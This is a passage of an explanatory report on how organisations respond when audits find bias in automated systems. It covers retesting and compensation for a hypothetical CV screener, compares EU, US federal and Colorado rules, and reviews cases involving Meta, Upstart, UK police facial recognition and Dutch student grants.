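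### Can the employer close the finding?

The employer removes the deduction, and the auditor checks the results for the next 1,000 men and 1,000 women. This time 500 men and 450 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.99.

The observed ratio is above 0.8, so the screener now complies with the employer's policy. It would probably comply even if the policy covered the long-run ratio, because the whole interval is above 0.8. If the true ratio hadn't changed since the first audit, an improvement this large would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The result also matches the forecast from the stored applications. On this evidence, the employer can close the finding.

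A smaller gap remains. If the true rates for men and women were equal, a difference of 50 people or more would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. The gap probably comes from the credit for long experience, because people with career breaks tend to have less of it. The auditor should record this as a separate, less serious issue. The gap also matters legally, because the employer now has a less discriminatory alternative on file, with a ratio of 0.95. The employer should either adopt that version or write down why one fewer good worker in 100 matters for this job and how confident it is in that figure.

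A retest with 100 people of each sex and the same selection rates would have been too small to settle the question, because the interval would run from about 0.67 to 1.21. Chance also tends to make corrections look better than they are. Auditors flag tools with unusually low ratios, and some of those ratios are low through bad luck, so the next result will often be higher even if nobody changes anything. Because chance can raise the ratio, the employer should fix the size of the retest in advance and not stop as soon as the ratio looks good.

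A senior manager outside recruitment could decide whether to close the finding, provided the auditor has confirmed the result. The head of recruitment shouldn't decide, because they are responsible for the correction. The auditor shouldn't decide alone either, because they can judge whether the evidence meets the criterion but don't run the business or answer for its risks. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, gives similar advice. It says audits should check that an organisation deals adequately with new risks, and that the system is reviewed by someone with enough authority who did not help to develop or operate it.

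If the tool fails the retest or the deadline passes, the matter should go to the board and use of the tool should stop automatically. Without an automatic stop, the employer would face no consequence for delaying. Closure should also lapse when the conditions it was based on change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings generally. A new version of the screener or a new cut-off would require another test.

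### Compensating people already rejected

An employer can often identify the people harmed by biased software more easily than those harmed by a biased recruiter, because it can run the software again. Suppose the employer rescores its old applications without the deduction and finds that 92 more women and 23 more men would have reached the next stage. These 115 people are a different group from the 120 women in the finding, which was the number needed to match the men's selection rate.

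The simplest remedy is to offer all 115 applicants an interview, but by then some will have other jobs and the employer may have filled its vacancies. If one in ten people who reach the next stage gets a job, the group lost about 11 or 12 jobs, and nobody can say who would have got them. The employer could estimate the total lost pay and divide it among the 115. US courts have sometimes divided back pay this way when they couldn't identify who would have been hired. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, a court can award back pay but not damages for distress or punitive damages, which are available only for intentional discrimination.

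Employers have a strong reason not to send a letter explaining the mistake, because the 115 people who receive it would also learn that they may have a legal claim. Most of them would never find out otherwise. A remedy process that depends on goodwill is most likely to fail at this step. Compensation also requires the employer to have kept the old applications and the old version of the screener, so the contract with the developer should provide for keeping both.

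### What four sets of rules require

Few laws set out a process this complete. Four sets of rules in Europe and the United States each cover some of it:

| Rules | What triggers action | Time allowed | Can the organisation refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An audit report that is not "positive" | One month to adopt a plan | Yes, with written reasons |
| EU AI Act, Articles 20 and 79 | The provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act, or a regulator finds that a system does | The provider must act immediately, and has at most 15 working days after a regulator's order | No, though it can dispute the breach |
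| US federal memo M-25-21 | An agency's high-impact AI lacks the required safeguards | One year from April 2025 to put them in place | Yes, with a waiver |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | A breach of duties on notices, records or review | Usually 60 days to put it right | It has no duty to correct a disparity |

The Digital Services Act is the only one of the four that requires both an outside audit and a response to it. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, not to an ordinary employer's hiring software. Their providers must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the Act, including its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that 19 providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024.

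If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. Under the rule reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform then has a month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The reports go to the European Commission. The social network X (2025), for example, responded to an audit report of 1 September with an implementation report dated September 2025.

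A month is enough to write a plan but not to correct much, so the deadline does more to make platforms respond than to make them fix problems quickly. Requiring reasons for a refusal is a good idea that hiring laws such as New York City's could copy. The main weakness is the standard the platform has to meet. Under the European Commission's audit rules, auditors base their criteria on information about the platform's own benchmarks. If the platform meets a benchmark the auditor considers inadequate, the conclusion can still be "positive with comments". A platform with easy benchmarks may therefore receive fairly mild recommendations.

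The EU's AI Act is stricter about correction but vaguer about bias. Under Article 20, as adopted in 2024, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. If the system also poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the regulator. Article 79 lets a national regulator examine a system it suspects of posing such a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the regulator must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can ban or restrict it if the company doesn't comply. A deployer that has reason to suspect such a risk must suspend use of the system.

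None of these articles sets a limit on how large a disparity can be. An auditor who reported a ratio of 0.76 would have to link it to a breach of some other duty, such as the duty to look for bias in the training data, or persuade the regulator that the screener threatens fundamental rights. Article 20 won't affect hiring tools until December 2027, because its start date for them was postponed. The EU's new permission to use sensitive data will help with retests. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also covers systems that aren't high-risk, if using the data is strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination.

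In memo M-25-21, OMB, the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI that lacks a set of minimum safeguards. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used as a principal basis for hiring federal staff or deciding on benefits. The safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring for effects that may violate civil rights, and a timely human review and chance to appeal "when appropriate". Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the remaining risk.

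That signature is useful because it makes one person answerable, and the official must receive the reviewer's comments before signing. But the memo requires shutdown for missing safeguards, not for a disparity. An agency that finds a ratio of 0.76 must take "appropriate mitigations", and largely decides for itself what is appropriate. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Limited pilots that the officer approves are exempt from the minimum safeguards. The memo does not call for an auditor from outside the agency.

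### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to requiring private companies to act on bias. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The new law removes the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

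The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer to tell applicants if it uses an automated tool that materially influences its decisions. If the employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the tool, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the tool's output.

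In the hiring case, a woman the screener rejected could correct errors in the dates of her career break, but she could not demand a correction to her score, because the law exempts scores and predictions. A human reviewer might advance her, but the deduction would still apply to everyone who didn't ask for a review. Individual appeals are a poor substitute for correcting the rule, especially because each applicant sees only one decision and can't know that a pattern exists.

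Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. That grace period isn't required for knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber complains that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement, and asks for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The complaint is reasonable, but applicants can't rely on the statement either.

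The law leaves Colorado's existing ban on discrimination in place and may make it more effective against biased software. In a discrimination case, the developer and deployer are each liable according to their share of the fault, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. A developer that built in a career-break deduction could therefore have to pay for part of the harm, which gives it a reason to remove the deduction even though no rule requires it to.

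Under California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, a business that lets software make a significant decision without human involvement must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Tools used solely to assess whether applicants can do the job are exempt, but only if they work for that purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully. An employer could therefore lose its exemption because of an audit finding, which is a stronger incentive than anything in New York City's law.

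### Corrections that US law forbids

US employment law forbids the fastest way to close the gap in the hiring case, which would be to give women a lower cut-off score. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate cut-off would also be a poor correction because it would help women who had never taken a career break, do nothing for men who had, and leave the deduction in place.

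Removing the deduction for everyone is much safer, because the new rule treats a man and a woman with the same CV alike. A constraint in training is harder to classify, because the developer used data on sex to train the model, even though the finished model needn't take an applicant's sex as an input. An employer should take legal advice before relying on this method.

An employer faces less legal risk if it redesigns a screener for future applicants than if it cancels results that people already have. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The employer in the example should offer places to the 115 people it wrongly excluded,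 without taking places away from men who have already advanced.

Federal policy has also turned against disparate-impact claims, which don't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give these claims low priority, and the Justice Department attacked the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule in a June 2026 opinion. Neither repeals Title VII, so applicants can still sue. States can also enforce their own laws. But an employer with a ratio of 0.76 now faces less risk from a federal investigation than in 2024, and more risk if its correction favours one group.

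### Should employers correct group disparities at all?

Critics of disparate-impact law argue that it encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent, because an employer that fears a ratio below 0.8 may choose people by sex or race to keep the ratio up. They also point out that many gaps begin in schools or families, long before anyone applies for a job, and argue that an employer shouldn't be held responsible for problems it didn't create. A correction can also leave some applicants worse off. If the employer in the example can still interview only 880 people, a ratio of 0.90 means that about 37 more women and 37 fewer men get an interview.

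Defenders reply that looking only for intent would miss most bias in software. The developer probably didn't intend to exclude women when it wrote the career-break rule. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required high-school diplomas and test scores that had no demonstrated connection to the work and excluded far more black applicants than white ones. Defenders also argue that removing such a barrier isn't favouritism, since 23 of the 115 people who benefit in the example are men.

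The two sides are often talking about different corrections. Critics have a strong case against group cut-offs, and against tuning a model until its ratio looks right without asking why the gap exists. Their case against removing a rule that has nothing to do with the job is much weaker. The 37 men who would lose their interviews got them only because the screener marked down other people for no good reason.

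The disagreement is harder to resolve if the rule does predict job performance. Suppose 65% of people with career breaks did the job well, compared with 70% of everyone else. A critic would let the employer use that information. A defender would ask whether the employer could measure the relevant skill directly, perhaps with a short work test, instead of penalising everyone who has taken a break. If such a test exists and costs little, both sides ought to prefer it, because it judges people on their own ability.

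Much then depends on who has to produce the evidence. The Justice Department has proposed a presumption that selection procedures are job-related. Under it, the employer in the example would not have to offer any evidence about career breaks. A rejected applicant would have to show that career breaks don't predict poor performance, but the performance records that could show this belong to the employer.

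## Do organisations fix the bias that audits find?

Some organisations fix the bias that audits find, especially when the correction also improves their product or they are under court scrutiny. Others adopt nearly all the recommendations but not the one most likely to change their decisions. In one British case, police chiefs ordered a correction and withdrew it a month later.

### Naming companies in public

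The 2018 Gender Shades study tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The study named the companies, and Buolamwini told them their results.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not covered. All three of the original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives IBM's accuracy before and after, which allows a comparison with the newcomers:

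| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women misclassified, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | About 17% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' errors may have halved for reasons other than being named. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored a year earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its product to them. There is no evidence that any did, and the drop is large enough that most of it is probably real, but only a test on new faces would show whether the improvement was general.

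The companies also had an easy decision, because reducing errors on darker-skinned women cut the products' overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

These results are now old, and they concern guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising an individual. On recognition, Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between groups remained in the September 2026 results from NIST, the US standards agency. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, says that in March 2025 the top-performing system wrongly matched West African women older than 65 at 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

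A ratio that large partly reflects how rarely the software makes mistakes with the men. If it wrongly matched one pair of men in 100,000, it would wrongly match about one pair of women in 280. The error rate for women might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, but not for a police search that compares one photograph with millions.

### A court settlement for Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook decides who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's algorithms then choose which of those people see it. Journalists and academics had reported for years that the second step skewed audiences by race and sex, even when the advertiser did not ask for that. The US housing department investigated, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta for housing discrimination and settled within a week.

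The US Department of Justice's page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists the settlement terms. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but trivial for a company of its size. It dropped a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that relate to protected characteristics. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System and agree numerical targets for it with the government.

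The targets concern the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and the people who see it, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the actual audience, the gap is ten percentage points. Meta has to measure the gap separately for sex and for estimated race.

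An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checked each of Meta's compliance reports. Meta proposed Guidehouse and the Justice Department consented. This is better than letting the auditee choose alone, but not as good as the random assignment used in Gujarat. For the first reporting period, Guidehouse calculated the gap for each housing advertisement itself instead of relying on Meta's calculations. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had verified that the system met the agreed standards. By October 2024, four more reports had followed. Meta has also extended the system beyond housing, which the settlement did not require.

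This is the strongest example of a verified correction among the published cases, but the measure has two weaknesses. Meta infers race, partly from surnames and addresses, and random errors in these inferences can hide part of a gap. Meta could also meet the target by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women, so a reviewer should also report how many people in each group the advertisement reached.

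Court oversight and regular review of the arrangement were also due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Advertising algorithms change constantly, and a system that met its targets in 2024 could miss them in 2027 without anyone outside the company noticing. The settlement could have continued oversight until Meta met a set condition, for example two years without a missed target, and required the company to keep publishing the figures afterwards.

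### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart is an American company whose models predict whether borrowers will repay, and lenders use the predictions to approve and price loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, and several senators wrote to the company. That December, without any court involvement, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model and publish the results.

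Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four reports. Before the testing began, Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their entrants' average test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority. If such a college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges.

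The law firm found no good evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, sex, national origin or age. It warned that its method could not detect stand-ins that the model creates by combining inputs. But it found that Upstart approved black applicants less often, and that the gap was large enough to call for a less discriminatory alternative.

The monitor also found disparities in interest rates for black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its threshold for further review. The announcement reproduced in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) incorrectly states that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

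In response, Upstart now tests for disparities before every model update and looks for an alternative model whenever the impact ratio falls below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. It also adopted most of the firm's rules for judging alternatives, such as rejecting one that would help black applicants by creating a new disparity against women.

Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Relman Colfax had found an alternative that would probably have been viable and reduced the disparity for black applicants. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended a rule for future models instead of that alternative.

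Its rule compares the alternative with the current model's margin of error, while Upstart measures the difference between the two models directly. To see why the two methods give different answers, suppose the current model scores 80.0 for accuracy and the alternative 79.4, each with a standard error of 0.5.

- *Relman Colfax's method.* The current model's 95% interval runs from 79.0 to 81.0. The alternative falls inside it, so Upstart should adopt the alternative.
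- *Upstart's method.* Both models were tested on the same borrowers, so a lucky sample flatters both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.98, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1. A gap of 0.6 is six times that, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate.

Upstart has the better test of whether the alternative is worse. But as the law firm points out, a loss can be certain and still too small to matter. The margin in the firm's own rule, however, depends on how much data the tester has. With four times as many borrowers, the interval would shrink to 79.5–80.5 and the same alternative would fail, even though neither model had changed.

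A tolerance based on the lender's ordinary practice would avoid both problems. Relman Colfax describes lenders that accept a model as long as its performance on later data is no more than 5% worse than during development. Such a lender can apply the same 5% tolerance when considering a fairer alternative. Because the lender chose that figure for business reasons, it can hardly argue that the same loss is unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce a racial disparity.

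Upstart replies that, unlike an ordinary lender, it depends on money from banks and investors, who care a great deal about accurate predictions. Relman Colfax calls its own evidence on the business effects mixed. The alternative predicted defaults about as well as the current model, but Upstart also has to predict who will repay early. Relman Colfax accepts that a court might side with Upstart. It also warns that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the current model's performance exactly, because they have already tuned the current model to do well on that measure.

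In their joint announcement of March 2024, the parties said that Upstart had adopted "nearly all" of the recommendations. That is accurate, but the one Upstart refused would probably have had the most effect on who gets a loan. Upstart says its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the law firm did not verify this. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that the company also called approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge". They may well be, but Upstart could still have chosen a model with a smaller gap.

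### A correction that lasted a month

British police can use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software scores each face for similarity and lists those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of a test of the software that the Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned.

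The laboratory used existing pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 police photographs with equal numbers from six groups. The person was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914, where any result was a false positive.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False positives: black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
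|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a black woman who wasn't in the database was almost 100 times as likely to return somebody else as the same search for a white woman. That ratio is imprecise, because the test included only 60 black women and the white women's rate is close to zero. The black women's rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%, and even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white people.

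UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

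The forces' complaint is serious because a missed match can leave a violent offender free. A stricter threshold would probably lose more correct matches in police use than in the laboratory's tests, where raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6 percentage points. The test photographs were mostly clear, while pictures from real crimes are often blurred or taken from a bad angle and will score lower. A strict threshold also creates a disparity in who is found. At 0.90 the software found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people.

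However, the fall from 56% to 14% measures leads, which can be wrong. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The police could have found out by taking a few hundred solved cases, running the original pictures at both settings, and counting how often the stricter setting missed the offender. Without that test, the council could not know whether it was losing useful evidence or avoiding false accusations.

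The council and the Home Office refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the police's own setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The summary says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but at 0.80 or below those circumstances include any search for a black woman.

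The people at risk are mostly those in the database, because a false positive turns somebody with an old custody photograph into a possible suspect. The laboratory points out that the mix of people police search for can affect who is falsely matched more than the software does. In the figures it used, white men made up 69% of arrests and black women 1%. If police searched in those proportions at a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the false top-ranked matches and black women 9%, about nine times black women's share of arrests.

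#### Who knew, and who checked

The bias did not become public until December 2025, more than a year after the reversal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, called it "a concerning in-built bias".

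The Home Office had meanwhile bought replacement software from another supplier, Idemia, and planned operational tests for early 2026. It says the police can use the new software at settings with no significant variation between groups. Updating the old software might also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the maker says later versions greatly reduced the bias. The maker has an interest in saying so, but the claim would have been easy to test.

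Until a replacement was ready, the Home Office relied on the rule that a trained operator and then an investigator must look at each match, and that neither may treat it as proof. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to check how forces were using the system.

The inspectors reported in November 2026. More than two years after police chiefs first heard about the problem, the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Investigators' checks were supposed to make up for this, but they were unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checks.

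Police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspection figures that CaraComp quotes. A threshold that produces matches in only 14% of searches is therefore very unlikely to have been in force for most of that year. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

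The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published the same month as the inspection, promises a law on police facial recognition and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If that body can see the threshold and must approve any change to it, police forces will find it much harder to undo a correction in private.

Essex Police acted more cautiously. It paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing one force's optional tool is easier than pausing a national system that detectives use about 25,000 times a month.

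### Recommendations that everyone accepts

Organisations accept, at least in part, nearly all the recommendations from the ICO's own audits. In 2026 the ICO made 107 recommendations to five police forces about facial recognition, and the forces accepted or partly accepted all of them (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). In its 2024 audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, the ICO found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. The companies accepted or partly accepted its recommendations.

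When an organisation accepts an audit's recommendation, it is promising to act, and that promise is easiest to make when the recommendation is general. A company can easily agree to "monitor for bias". It would find it harder to agree to raise an impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.90 by June, because someone could check whether it had done so. These audits also covered data protection as a whole, including how long organisations keep data and what they tell people, so many of the recommendations had little to do with gaps between groups.

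Unlike a campaign group or a researcher, a regulator can return with legal powers. The useful figures would be the share of recommendations that the ICO confirmed had been carried out when it made a second visit, and the error rates for each group before and after.

### Repaying students in the Netherlands

Few organisations compensate the people whom a biased system has harmed. The Dutch agency DUO, which pays student grants, is an exception. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but students from migrant families were more likely to fit it.

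Journalists reported in 2023 that nearly all the students whom lawyers were defending against fraud accusations came from such families. An outside audit confirmed the pattern. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and decided to return fines and reclaimed grants to the students the profile had selected.

The government repaid students without making each one prove that the profile had singled them out unfairly. This made repayment much simpler, because no student could have proved it alone, though it also meant returning money to some who had broken the rules. A private employer would probably resist paying on those terms, but an agency that reclaimed money based on a discriminatory search has a weaker claim to keep it.

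### What separates correction from inaction?

| Case | Who found the bias | What pushed the organisation | What it changed | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis companies | Academic researchers | Publicity | New versions with fewer errors | The same research project |
| Meta | Journalists, academics and the housing department | A lawsuit | A new delivery system with numerical targets | A reviewer Meta proposed |
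| Upstart | Campaigners, then an agreed monitor | Publicity and pressure from senators | Its tests, but not its standard for accuracy | The monitor, in part |
| UK police | A laboratory working for the Home Office | Nobody outside government until December 2025 | The threshold, for a month | Inspectors, two years later |
| DUO | Journalists, then outside auditors | Publicity | The profile, and past decisions | Outside auditors confirmed the bias, not the repayments |

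Much of the difference between these cases comes from how the correction affects the organisation. The face-analysis companies got a better product from theirs, while the police lost leads and Upstart feared losing investors. An organisation that would be harmed by a correction usually has a reason to refuse it if it can. Of these organisations, only Meta faced a court that could stop it from refusing.

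Who can complain also matters. When the police threshold rose, the forces immediately noticed that they had fewer leads, and they knew whom to contact. The people protected by the stricter setting did not know they had been at risk, and neither did the regulator that might have spoken for them. A remedy process should therefore treat withdrawing a correction like closing a finding. Someone outside the team that benefits should have to approve the withdrawal, based on evidence about correct and incorrect results, and the reason should be recorded.

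Diakopoulos suggests that an organisation has less room to contest its responsibility when it can't fault an audit's methods. The Upstart case partly supports this. The argument there had moved from whether black applicants fared worse to how much accuracy the company should give up to reduce the disparity, and a better measurement of the disparity doesn't help answer that question. Meta and the Justice Department had settled the equivalent question in advance by agreeing targets.

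None of this evidence is conclusive. Meta had court oversight, a numerical target and an outside reviewer at the same time, so its case can't show which mattered most.

### The cases nobody hears about

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often organisations correct bias. Suppose that 100 audits find bias and organisations fix it in 40 cases. If half of the fixes become public but only a tenth of the failures do, there will be 20 published fixes and 6 published failures, and organisations will seem to fix bias 77% of the time. If journalists instead uncover half of the failures and companies mention only a tenth of the fixes, the apparent rate will be 12%.

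Both kinds of selection affect these cases. Several auditors in New York said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, and some of those clients may have quietly fixed their tools. The police reversal became public only because reporters obtained internal documents. Every case in the table also involves a large organisation that attracted attention from journalists, researchers, campaigners or government, which a small firm doesn't get when a CV screener it bought does badly in an audit.

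Some cases are hard to count as successes or failures. Researchers tested a correction to the hospital risk score only on stored data, and a fix tested that way may never reach a patient. Amsterdam gave up its welfare model, but withdrawing a model can be the right decision.

A fairer count of how often organisations fix bias would have to start before anyone knows the audit results. A regulator could register every audit when it begins, as medical researchers register trials, and record two years later whether a retest confirmed a correction. The register would then include audits that found no bias and those that organisations would rather not publicise.
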